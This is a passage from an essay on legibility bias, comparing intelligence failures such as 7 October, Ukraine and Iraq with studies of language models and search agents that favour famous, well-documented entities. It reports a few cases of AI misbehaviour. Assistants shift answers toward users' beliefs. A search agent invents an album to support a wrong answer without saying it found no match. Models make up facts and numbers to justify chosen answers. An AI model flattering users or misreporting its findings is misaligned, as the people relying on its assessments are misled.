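The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 seems at first to be a much stronger case. Gunmen from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. They crossed one of the world's most heavily monitored borders with bulldozers, motorcycles and paragliders, after using cheap drones to knock out cameras and remote-controlled guns. The *New York Times* reported that Israel's signals intelligence unit had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios the year before because it thought doing so was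 a waste of effort.

Yet more than a year before the attack, Israeli intelligence services had obtained a Hamas document of about 40 pages, which they called Jericho Wall, that set out much of what later happened. In July 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas had just rehearsed something very similar, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, traced the failure to a long-standing belief that Hamas did not want a full-scale war and could not carry out such an invasion. A week later the security service Shin Bet admitted in its own inquiry that it had seen versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not treated it as a real threat. It also pointed to its shortage of human sources in Gaza and to a government policy of buying quiet, though the prime minister's allies rejected this as blame-shifting.

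Concealment mattered on the day because Hamas told most of its fighters about the attack very late. But discounting a document that analysts had already read was the more serious error, and a planner with better search would not have avoided it.

### Forecasts of a quick Russian victory

American intelligence correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine in February 2022, but was much less accurate about what would happen next. According to press reports from early that month, General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Many outside experts also expected a short war. Russia had far more tanks, aircraft and missiles than Ukraine, and the numbers were public.

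Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien reviewed these forecasts in *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (2024). They found that analysts had relied heavily on equipment counts and Russian accounts of military reform, and had written very little about Ukraine's armed forces. This is probably the closest of the modern cases to legibility bias, because the forecasters overrated the better-documented army and underrated the other. Ukraine had a formal state army with modern weapons, so neither low technology nor informality explains why analysts neglected it.

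Will to fight is hard to judge even in a well-documented army. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, told senators that he had been wrong to doubt the Ukrainians' will to fight. Six months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, officials had overestimated the Afghan security forces' will to fight. Those forces had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, and their American sponsors had audited them for years, but they collapsed within weeks. In both cases officials gave too much weight to what they could count.

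The rival explanation is that the forecasters judged Russia's forces fairly well but did not foresee how badly its leaders would use them. The Kremlin expected little resistance, sent too few infantry along too many routes and told many of its soldiers about the invasion only at the last moment. With a competent plan, the invasion might have gone much more as they forecast. They also had some reason to be pessimistic about Ukraine, because its forces in Crimea had given up almost without firing a shot in 2014.

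### Iraq's missing weapons

Analysts sometimes overrate threats they cannot see, rather than underrate them. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors from the Iraq Survey Group searched for well over a year and found no stockpiles of these weapons and no sign that the nuclear programme had restarted.

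The evidence for Iraqi weapons had been thin. The agencies' claims about mobile biological laboratories depended largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. American officers had not been allowed to question him. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that analysts had started from the assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons. When searches found nothing, they took it as a sign that Iraq hid its weapons well. Thin documentation made the threat look larger because analysts who believed in this concealment filled the gaps with the worst case.

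One reason for this was that analysts had recently underrated a hidden programme and did not want to repeat the error. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further advanced than the agencies had thought. Another reason was that Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspections for years. Jervis, who also studied this case, argued that better analysis would have made the agencies much less confident but probably would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed.

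As with Vietnam, some people blame politics, since the Bush administration clearly wanted a case for war. The Silberman–Robb commission found no instance of officials pressing analysts to change a judgement, though it acknowledged that the climate did not encourage doubt. Pressure from Washington also cannot easily explain why French, German and other foreign services, whose governments opposed the invasion, believed that Iraq probably had some banned weapons.

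### How often does the error occur?

Laitin's objection to Scott applies to these cases too. People select them because they went wrong, so they cannot show how common the error is. Historians who look for underrated militias will find some, but they could also find exaggerated secret weapons if they looked for those.

Finding the rate requires checking every judgement of a certain kind. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes did this for 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and where their probabilities were off, they had mostly been too cautious. This result shows that a history of disasters gives too bleak a picture of analysts, and it sets a high baseline for AI agents. Mandel and Barnes compared senior analysts with junior ones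 and easy questions with hard ones, but did not compare forecasts about well-documented actors with forecasts about obscure ones, so the rate of legibility bias in human analysts is unknown too.

### Heuer and competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA for decades, tried to explain such errors in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He thought analysts usually failed because of how they handled the information they had, and that collecting more could make things worse. He cited an experiment in which the psychologist Paul Slovic gave eight experienced horse-race handicappers 5, then 10, 20 and 40 pieces of information about the horses in each race. Their predictions did not improve on average, but their confidence rose steadily. By analogy, an analyst with a thick file on a navy may be more certain about it than one with a thin file, but no more accurate.

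Heuer also described an experiment on missing information in which researchers gave car mechanics a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was to blame. Some mechanics got a diagram with several common causes removed. They should have added the full share of the missing causes to the category for other problems, but they added only about half of it. People without a mechanic's training did worse. A planner that works from a list of hostile forces may make the same mistake if the list has no entry for couriers.

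Heuer's best-known remedy is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and all the evidence down the side, then judges how well each item fits each hypothesis. An item that fits all of them equally well does not help the analyst choose between them, however reliable it is. The analyst then tries to reject hypotheses and prefers the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two doubtful items and notes what future events would overturn it.

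Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the militia above the port gets its money and orders by sea or overland. Fifty articles about the enemy navy's new ships fit both hypotheses, so they don't help the analyst choose between them. If the shelling continued through a month when storms closed the coast, that is evidence against the sea route. Heuer's method therefore discards the material that makes a well-documented actor look important. Heuer also told analysts to ask what they should be seeing if each hypothesis were true, which matters when an actor leaves few traces. But his method can only test explanations that somebody has listed, so an analyst who never thought of couriers might compare only explanations that involve ships.

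Controlled trials of ACH have been disappointing. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested it on 24 people, half of them with experience of intelligence work. It reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among those without intelligence experience. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, gave a task whose correct answers were probabilities to analysts who had just learned ACH and to colleagues who used no set method. The ACH group was better at telling which information was useful, but its final judgements were slightly less accurate.

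Adjusting the estimates afterward did help. Mandel and colleagues made each analyst's probabilities add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. But averaging would not remove legibility bias if all the analysts read the same lopsided archive, because it only removes errors that differ from one analyst to another.

### Confirmation bias and structured techniques in language models

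Researchers have begun trying the same techniques on language models. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the conclusions from 988 finished documents, such as accident reports and research papers. They asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating, first directly and then with access to 12 structured techniques adapted from intelligence work, including ACH. Another language model compared the answers in pairs to produce a rating for each model. The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60, on a scale where the best and worst models were more than 300 points apart. Strong models were no more likely to benefit than weak ones.

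The effect of the techniques varied by subject, which the averages don't show. In accident investigations, the subject most like intelligence work, 12 of the 15 models did better with the techniques, while in biomedical science 13 did worse. One reason may be that the accident cases required a set of competing explanations, which ACH produces, while the biomedical cases required only one.

Zhong and colleagues also found that some models worked out several good explanations along the way but dropped most of them from the final answer. This could be a serious problem in a planner, which might mention the couriers in its notes but leave them out of its briefing. The ratings measure how well grounded, distinct and useful the hypotheses are, not whether they turned out to be true. A technique could therefore improve a model's rating without making its assessments more accurate.

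Tests of confirmation bias in models seem to contradict each other. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) gave 45 models short scenarios designed to trigger eight biases. In one, a patient assumes they have the flu, a doctor says it might be strep throat, and the patient has to choose a medicine. The models resisted confirmation bias 87–90% of the time on average, depending on how detailed the question was, and GPT-4.1 resisted it 99% of the time. The models were much worse at resisting stereotypes based on a person's appearance.

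In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) made models gather their own evidence in a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, asked them to discover it by proposing other triples, and told them whether each one fitted. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so every answer was yes and they became surer of a wrong guess. A triple such as 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake. The eleven model setups in the study also mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess, and those that did so more tended to solve fewer puzzles.

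Instructions written for people helped some of the models. One was to construct a triple opposite in some respect to the last one, and the other was to look for two complementary rules at once. Among the six setups that reasoned at length before answering, the two instructions together raised average success from 42% to 56%. Among the five that answered directly, the first instruction raised success from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. These models are now old, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 73% of the puzzles without help.

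The two studies are compatible, because recognising a biased choice is easier than designing a test that could prove oneself wrong. An AI planner has to design such a test whenever it decides what to search for. If it believes that the militia depends on the sea, it may keep looking up ships and finding them. Trying to confirm a guess is still not always a bad strategy because, as Jhaveri and colleagues note, the attempt can disprove a guess that is broader than the truth.

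Neither study tested legibility bias. One used number puzzles, which have no famous or obscure answers to choose between. Knipper and colleagues tested availability, the habit of judging by what comes easily to mind, but their scenarios included the vivid example, such as a friend's story about a frightening flight. If an AI planner misjudged the couriers, the bias would come from its training data, and its instructions would contain no such story.

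### Which human causes a model shares

A language model may defer to the people it works for, even without a direct counterpart to the career fears that kept officers in Saigon to the official ceiling. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that AI assistants often shift their answers toward what a user appears to believe, partly because the human ratings used in training reward agreement. If a commander tells an AI planner that the militia is a nuisance, the planner may produce an assessment that agrees.

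Politics also affects a model through its sources. In late 1967 MACV announced that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000. The training data of a model trained on that year's newspapers would include that figure many times, but not Adams's memo, which was secret. If the model worked from an official order of battle, it would also omit the people whom officials had decided to leave out.

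Secrecy harms models and people in similar ways. MACV made little use of intercepted radio signals, which the CIA did use, and an AI planner without access to a classified network has the same kind of gap. The Shah's illness was hidden from human analysts and would have been hidden from a model too. A planner with access to everything could at least avoid the departmental restrictions that stop analysts from seeing each other's files, although its owners may have good security reasons for keeping those restrictions.

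Of the causes of these failures, lack of time and staff applies least to a model. In 1966 Adams was one of very few people reading the captured documents closely. A current model could go through a similar archive in hours, if somebody had translated or scanned it and thought to ask. Using a model might also help with Jervis's problem of beliefs that no evidence can overturn, because an investigator can give the model the same file with and without one assumption and compare the two assessments. In Saigon, by contrast, Hawkins's real estimate came out only because he confided it to a colleague.

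## How a model's exposure to an entity affects its judgement

Because the written record is uneven, an AI planner may have less information about the couriers than about the navy. Even with the relevant facts, it may also rate the couriers as less important merely because their name is rare. Researchers have studied both effects, mostly with rivers, celebrities and trivia questions.

### What models know about obscure subjects

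*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2023 studies of how a subject's popularity affects what models know about it. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues showed that models learn facts about popular subjects much more readily than facts about obscure ones, and that making models larger helps mostly with the popular ones. Alex Mallen and colleagues measured fame by Wikipedia page views and found that models recalled facts about famous subjects more accurately.

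The gap persists in newer models. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked models to list everything they knew about each of 600 subjects. It measured recall, the share of facts from Wikipedia and web search results that a model's list covered. It grouped the subjects by the number of statements about each in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia.

| Statements in Wikidata | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
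|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 24.2% | 26.4% | 7.5% |
| 20–49 | 28.5% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 50 or more | 38.7% | 36.2% | 8.1% |

Most of the increase is in the top group, which makes up only 5% of the subjects in the full collection. Llama 4 Scout recalls so little that fame makes hardly any difference. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which told the models that they might list 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects but only 5 or 10 for less popular ones. But even the most obscure subjects had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, far more than the couriers have.

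The length of a model's answer doesn't always reflect how much the model knows. In another of Giordano and Razniewski's tests, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, twice as many as for any other kind of subject. They suspect that safety training had taught it to avoid talking about individuals. They also asked about 100 things that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. An AI planner whose training data didn't cover a militia could therefore return nothing, or a detailed but fictional order of battle.

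### Judgements of popularity

Testing whether models also rate familiar things more highly requires knowing what text they were trained on. Most developers keep their training data secret, but the makers of the OLMo models publish theirs. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of this data and measured pretraining exposure, which is how often an entity appears in the training text. The study started with 5,000 random entities of each of five types: people, places, organisations, works of art and products. After removing ambiguous names, such as "us" for the United States, it kept the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned entities of each type, or 2,000 in all.

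They then asked two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, how popular these entities were. In one version, the model scored each entity from 0 to 1,000. In the other, it chose the more popular of two entities, and the researchers converted its choices into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. The table shows the rank correlation between each ranking and the ranking by exposure, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

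| Ranking | All entities | Least mentioned | Most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Smaller model, pairs | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Larger model, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Larger model, pairs | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |

The correlations across all entities are high partly because the sample leaves out moderately famous entities. A model that could tell the famous half from the obscure half, but ordered the entities within each half at random, would still get a correlation of 0.75. The correlations within each half are more informative, and they are weak among the least mentioned entities. Exposure might therefore lead a model to rank a navy above a courier network, but it probably has much less influence on how the model ranks a dozen obscure militias.

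Mozafari and colleagues conclude that exposure shapes these judgements more than real-world popularity does, but their evidence is thin. They compare both the models' rankings and page views with exposure, but this doesn't show how closely the rankings match page views. Exposure and page views are also so closely correlated that it is hard to tell which one the models' rankings reflect.

The main limitation of this evidence for legibility bias is that the OLMo models were asked to judge popularity, not danger. How often a name appears in print is good evidence of how popular it is, so it is sensible for a model to rely on exposure when judging popularity. Relying on exposure to judge which of two armed groups is more dangerous could be a serious mistake.

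### Comparing rivers and cities

Popularity bias is a model's tendency to choose the better-known entity, or rank it highly, even when fame is irrelevant to the question. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests for this bias with questions that have a definite answer, such as which of two rivers is longer. The study covers ten kinds of comparison, including city populations, mountain heights and the heat of chilli peppers, and ten open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It measures fame by page views, not by how often an entity appears in the training data.

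They also asked each model for the numbers separately, such as each river's length in kilometres, which made it possible to tell ignorance from poor judgement. The models often chose the wrong river even though the lengths they gave pointed to the right one. On average, every model would have done better by comparing its own numbers.

Fame is difficult to isolate because it often goes with size. Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain, so a model that picks Everest might know its height or might just recognise the name. Lehmann and colleagues therefore classified every question by four yes-or-no features:

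- whether the larger entity was also the more famous one
- whether the question named it first
- whether its name was more closely associated with words such as "longest" or "biggest"
- whether the model's own numbers gave the right answer

Four such features have 16 possible combinations, and the researchers kept an equal number of questions for each. In the resulting sample, fame pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, whatever the values of the other three features.

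They could then calculate a risk ratio for fame:

risk ratio = accuracy when the larger entity is more famous ÷ accuracy when it is less famous

A ratio of 1 would mean fame made no difference. If a model answered 60% of questions correctly when fame pointed to the right answer and 50% when it pointed to the wrong one, the ratio would be 1.2. The actual ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25, and the effect appeared in both large and small models. Associations with words such as "longest" had a slightly weaker effect, with ratios of about 1.05 to 1.15.

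The order of the names mattered more than how well known they were. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model tended to pick. A test of how planners rank threats would therefore have to vary the order of the list. Otherwise, a planner that picks the navy because it is listed first could appear to be biased toward the navy.

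The balanced sample controls only for the four features that the researchers measured. Famous places may differ in other ways, such as having shorter or more familiar names that are easier for a model to process. The researchers calculate that a fairly weak unmeasured factor could account for the popularity effect, while the effect of order is much harder to explain this way.

The larger models used shortcuts more selectively. They tended to rely on their own numbers when these were accurate, and on fame and other cues when their numbers were poor or changed with the wording of the question. The smallest models showed little sign of this. Relying on fame can be reasonable, but a model is then most likely to do it for subjects it knows little about. With the couriers, poor knowledge and a bias toward famous names would then skew the model's judgement in the same direction.

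### Reasoning before answering

Lehmann and colleagues also let three Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before answering, which raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. The effects of fame, order and word association became negligible in the two larger models, but the effect of fame stayed about the same in the smallest.

In their written reasoning, some models seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. The numbers could also change with the question. When asked directly for the heights, the largest model gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 metres for Grand Colombier, which would make Mount Davis higher. When it reasoned about which was lower, it gave 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis. The real heights are 979 and 1,534 metres.

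Reasoning probably helps here because it leads a model to recall two numbers and compare them. A planner could do the same with the tonnage of two navies. But nobody publishes a figure for how much a militia depends on its couriers, so the planner has no such number to recall. It might infer their importance from other facts, such as where the militia gets its money, but comparing river lengths doesn't test how well a model makes that kind of inference.

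### Famous wrong answers

To study popularity bias, Abdallah and colleagues took 12,210 multiple-choice questions from four existing datasets and had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers for each, ranging from household names to obscure ones. They made several versions of each question with the same right answer but different wrong ones. In one version, which they call the "popular trap", all three wrong answers are more famous than the right one, and in another all three are less famous. They tested 22 open models on every version.

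Some of their most striking results follow from this design. They report that when models fell into the trap on questions they had answered correctly without options, 99.8% of the wrong answers were more famous names. But every wrong answer in the trap is more famous than the right one, so a model that guessed at random would produce the same result. The strong negative correlation between fame and correctness in the trap, which averaged −0.88, has the same problem.

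Accuracy is a better test. If fame attracted the models, they should have done worse when the wrong answers were famous. On average they did not. They scored 43.8% in the trap, 43.3% in the reversed version and 42.5% with randomly chosen wrong answers. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous wrong answers were easy to rule out because they had little to do with the question. This could have hidden a real bias. The reversed version also used random wrong answers whenever there were too few obscure ones, which makes the comparison less clean.

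Stronger models from 2024 and 2025 did show the expected pattern on one of the datasets, 874 questions that require combining several facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.7% in the trap and 67.3% in the reversed version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.4% and 64.6%. The ratios of the higher score to the lower are 1.15 and 1.17, within the range that Lehmann and colleagues found for rivers and cities. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 70.1% with random wrong answers and 64.5% in the trap, so reasoning did not remove the effect.

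Another version offers one very famous name, two obscure ones and "None of the above", which is the correct answer. The models chose the famous name 34% of the time and the correct answer only 11%, so the two obscure names must have shared the other 55%, or about 27% each. The famous name therefore had an advantage, but the models' failure to reject all three names was a much bigger problem. The car mechanics in Heuer's example similarly underrated causes missing from their diagram.

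### Correcting for popularity

Abdallah and colleagues propose that the bias arises because the probability a model gives an option is the product of how familiar the option is and how well it fits the question. If so, dividing the probability by the familiarity should give a better answer. They did not examine the models' internals to check this.

Their correction method, PopDebias, estimates how strong the bias is for each question. It uses signs such as how famous the model's preferred option is and how confident the model is in it, and it learns how to read these signs from a small set of questions with known answers. It then reduces the probability of each option according to its fame:

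weight = 1 − bias strength × (option's popularity ÷ highest popularity among the options)

In their worked example, the bias strength is 0.732. The model prefers option A, but the right answer is C.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Model's probability | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Weight | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Probability after reweighting | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

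The reweighted probabilities are the third row multiplied by the second and scaled to add up to 1. A last step moves them all closer to 25%, which lowers the model's confidence but does not change its choice.

PopDebias raised average accuracy in the trap from 43.8% to 75.8%. The gain is less impressive because the least famous option in the trap is always right, so a program that always chose it would score 100% without reading the question. When the wrong answers were picked at random, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 49.6%, which may be closer to the gain one could expect in practice. Even this smaller gain may depend on the datasets, in which the right answer was usually an obscure name.

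PopDebias would be hard to apply to threats. Its designers learned how much to discount fame from thousands of questions with known answers. Military planners have no comparable record of how often the lesser-known of two groups proved more dangerous. A planner that discounted fame too heavily would overrate obscure groups. Like Heuer's method, PopDebias can only adjust options that somebody has listed.

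In these tests, warning models that popular options might be wrong, or telling them to think step by step, improved accuracy in the trap by no more than about 4 points. Abdallah and colleagues took the most probable letter immediately after the word "Answer", so their models apparently had no chance to write out any reasoning. That may be why these results seem to contradict those with Qwen3.

### Naming the group behind a cyberattack

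Cyberattack attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, is closer to threat assessment than trivia is. Some hacking groups are the subject of hundreds of reports, while others are barely known. If models favor familiar names, they are likely to attribute attacks by obscure groups to famous ones.

Published figures for how accurately models attribute cyberattacks vary widely. *CyLens*, a 2025 paper on models built for this kind of work, reports that GPT-4o identified the right attacker 40% of the time, compared with 80–84% for its own much smaller models. In different tests, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* that GPT-5 linked attacks to the right group 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 65%. Accuracy alone can't show whether models are biased toward famous groups, which would require checking whether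 the groups they wrongly blamed were better known than the real attackers.

The errors that these papers describe have several causes. Meng and colleagues found that models treated widely available hacking tools as the signature of a particular group, and gave conflicting answers when their sources disagreed. They also found that heavy coverage by certain data feeds skewed recommendations about what to repair first toward particular vendors. This resembles legibility bias, but it concerns defensive measures and not the attacker's identity. In one example from *CyLens*, OpenAI's o1 wrote only of an "outside attacker" when it should have named Mirai, a notorious network of hijacked devices, so its error was vagueness and not a preference for a famous name.

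A group's fame may also make attacks harder to attribute, because attackers sometimes plant false clues that point to somebody else. A group whose methods are described in hundreds of public reports is easier to imitate than an undocumented one. All the models that Meng and colleagues tested had difficulty detecting such false flags. The best, GPT-5, scored 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### When fame is a useful guide

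One could defend the models' preference for famous things by arguing that it usually helps, since famous things are often bigger or more important. Before Lehmann and colleagues balanced their sample, the more famous entity was also the larger one in 68% of comparisons between countries, 63% between cities and 61% between rivers. For buildings the figure was 50%, the same as chance.

Someone who knows nothing else about two rivers should therefore bet on the famous one. A perfect reasoner with an imprecise memory would also favor the famous river, which would give it a risk ratio above 1 in the balanced sample, where the researchers had deliberately made fame uninformative. So the models' risk ratios of 1.1 to 1.25 do not by themselves prove that the models were making a mistake.

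The mistake would be to give fame too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% sure, on other grounds, that the lesser-known river is longer. If fame is right 61% of the time and is independent of the other evidence, the other river's fame should lower the model's confidence to about 72% but not change its answer. The models failed to use their own better numbers, which suggests that they relied too much on shortcuts. However, the order of the names may account for most of the lost accuracy, and the results do not show how much fame reduced accuracy on ordinary questions.

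The equivalent of the 61% figure for armed groups is unknown, and it could be below 50%. For chemical elements, the more famous of two had the higher atomic number only 24% of the time. Hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are famous because they are common, and they happen to be light. An armed group may likewise be famous because it operates where journalists can reach it, in which case its fame would be a poor guide to whether it could close a port.

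## What follows when a search finds nothing

The models that compared rivers and celebrities mostly worked from memory, but many planners can search the web or an archive. If the bias comes from what a model remembers, looking things up might remove it. A planner that has never read about the militia above the port could find a local news story in seconds. Yandex's finding that a small model with search beat a larger one without it also suggests this. Developers of search agents, which are language models that run many searches in a row and read the results, also rely on models being able to look up what they don't know. *SearchArt* (2026) builds training tasks around obscure entities because a model is unlikely to know the answers and has to search for them.

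This argument works for obscure actors that somebody has described. *SearchArt* takes its entities from databases built from Wikipedia and selects those with enough linked facts to make a hard question. The couriers could never be the subject of one of its tasks, and a planner may not even have a name to search for. Critics can add that search may favour prominent websites and widely spoken languages.

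### How search agents handle obscure subjects

*OpenResearcher* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify a musician from clues about album titles, record labels and an interview. The agent ran 64 searches but never opened a page, so it read only the snippets in the search results. It considered J. Cole, Paul Simon and the band Jimmy Eat World, then settled on the American rapper Tyler, The Creator with 55% confidence, and made up a 35th album to support that answer. The right answer was Gyedu-Blay Ambolley, a Ghanaian highlife musician.

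*OpenResearcher* attributes this error, which looks like popularity bias, to the agent's failure to open any pages. A single failure chosen as an illustration also can't show how often agents fall back on famous names. For a planner, it is more worrying that the agent did not report that it had found no match. A planner that behaved this way might search for the militia's supplier, find nothing, and name the navy anyway.

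Larger tests have used academic papers, which are easier to find than militias because they have titles, abstracts and citations. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested seven agents on gathering the literature on a topic and compared their lists with the papers that experts had cited. The best of the seven, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of those papers. Three newer agents found at most 25%, and they improved mainly by listing more papers, so more of what they listed was irrelevant. Experts choose what to cite partly by taste, so the agents did not necessarily miss three-quarters of the important work.

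In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), agents looked for papers that had inspired later research. About half of the target papers never came up in any search. The agents also dropped many papers they had found. In one case, an ordinary retrieval program ranked two target papers first and fifth, and both agents found them in their first search. One agent kept only one in its final ranking, and the other kept neither. A planner could lose the police memo about the couriers in the same way.

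Longer searches don't reliably help. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) compared six agents on difficult questions and found only a weak link between how much an agent searched and how good its answers were. The agents often found useful evidence early, then kept searching with little benefit. The best agents repeated themselves far less. A commander who hears that a planner ran 64 searches should therefore not be reassured without knowing what it searched for. More material can also make results worse, as extra data did for conflict forecasts in one test.

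### Prominent sites and local languages

AI search does not seem to favour prominent websites more than ordinary search engines do. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 55,936 queries to six AI search services, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and to Google and Bing. The AI services tended to cite less popular sites and spread their citations slightly more evenly. Of all the sites in the results, 37% appeared only in the AI services' results.

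But the AI services cited fewer pages, an average of 4.3 per answer compared with 10.3 for the ordinary engines. Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%. (Both have since had several new versions.) The queries came mostly from topics trending in the United States in the summer of 2025, and entertainment was the largest category. A little-visited website can be about a famous singer, so these results don't show that AI search reaches obscure subjects. Zhang and colleagues also found that the services favoured sites with well-structured pages and readable text, which would not help an agent find a scanned ledger from a rural police station.

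The evidence on language is worse for the defenders of search. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) gave six open models an English question, a set of relevant documents and a sentence from a good answer. Each model had to cite the document that supported the sentence. They then translated that document into another language and left the others in English. The table shows how often three of the larger models chose the right document.

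| Language of the right document | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.0% | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| Spanish | 77.4% | 80.2% | 76.0% |
| Arabic | 72.6% | 78.4% | 67.3% |
| Swahili | 54.7% | 74.0% | 67.3% |

Since the content stayed the same, the models were apparently less likely to cite a fact because it was in Swahili. Some of the drop could come from the translations, which Ki and colleagues made with Google Translate. A model might also take in a fact without citing it. But the models sometimes cited irrelevant English documents, which is hard to explain by bad translation.

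The models partly preferred the language of the question, whatever that was. A planner working on the port might therefore do better if it also asked its questions in the language spoken in the hills, but only if the search returned local documents. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) warns that language preference can make these systems overlook relevant documents in languages with less online text.

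### Inference from silence

Suppose the planner searches well, in every relevant language, and still finds no trace of any couriers. What it should conclude depends on how likely the search was to miss them if they exist. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

chance the group exists = (prior × miss rate) ÷ (prior × miss rate + 1 − prior)

The prior is the probability, before the search, that the group exists. The miss rate is the chance that the search would find no trace of the group if it does exist. The formula assumes that a search never turns up traces of a group that doesn't exist.

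Suppose 200 of 1,000 valleys contain a hostile group, so the prior is 20%. If the groups are courier networks, a search misses them 70% of the time, but if they are regular battalions, it misses them only 5% of the time.

| | Courier networks | Battalions |
|---|---|---|
| Valleys with a group that the search misses | 140 | 10 |
| Valleys with no group | 800 | 800 |
| Valleys where the search finds nothing | 940 | 810 |
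| Chance that such a valley has a group | 15% | 1% |

An empty search almost rules out a battalion but hardly changes the odds of a courier network. If a planner had learned what an empty search means mostly from well-documented subjects, it could easily make the mistake of treating couriers like battalions. Across twenty valleys where the search found nothing, it would then expect 0.25 courier networks, when the right number is about three. This would also be legibility bias as defined earlier, since a rating of 1% would be accurate for battalions but far too low for couriers.

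American intelligence made a similar mistake in 1998, when it reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer argued that the report had confused an unproven hypothesis with a disproven one. A government planning a test would try to hide its preparations, so seeing none was weak evidence that India had no such plan.

An empty search should also never raise the probability that a group exists, because it is at least as likely when there is no group. It can support only the narrower claim that the group, if it exists, hides well. Analysts confused these two claims when they took the lack of finds in Iraq as a sign of skilful concealment.

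Repeating a search of the same archive adds little, because the results are not independent. If they were, and each search had a 70% chance of missing the couriers, ten empty results would cut the probability that the couriers exist from 20% to less than 1%. Suppose instead that there is a 60% chance that nobody has written about the network even if it exists, and that one search finds a page, if there is one, 75% of the time. A single search still has a 70% chance of missing an existing network. Ten searches would almost certainly find any page that exists, but the miss rate can't fall below 60%, because there may be no page to find. The probability that the couriers exist therefore levels off at 13%, however long the planner searches.

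The miss rate is hard to know. One way to estimate it is to take groups that came to light later, for instance through trials or captured papers, and check how many a search of earlier documents would have found. This would probably underestimate the miss rate, because the groups that hid best never came to light.

Simply asking a language model for the probabilities is risky. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, in separate chats, about fighting between India and Pakistan. The model gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures", which means the same thing. It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. These examples were picked to illustrate inconsistency, and the model was running with little reasoning, so they don't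 show how common such errors are. But a change of wording that triples an estimate could hide most of the difference between the estimates for couriers and battalions.

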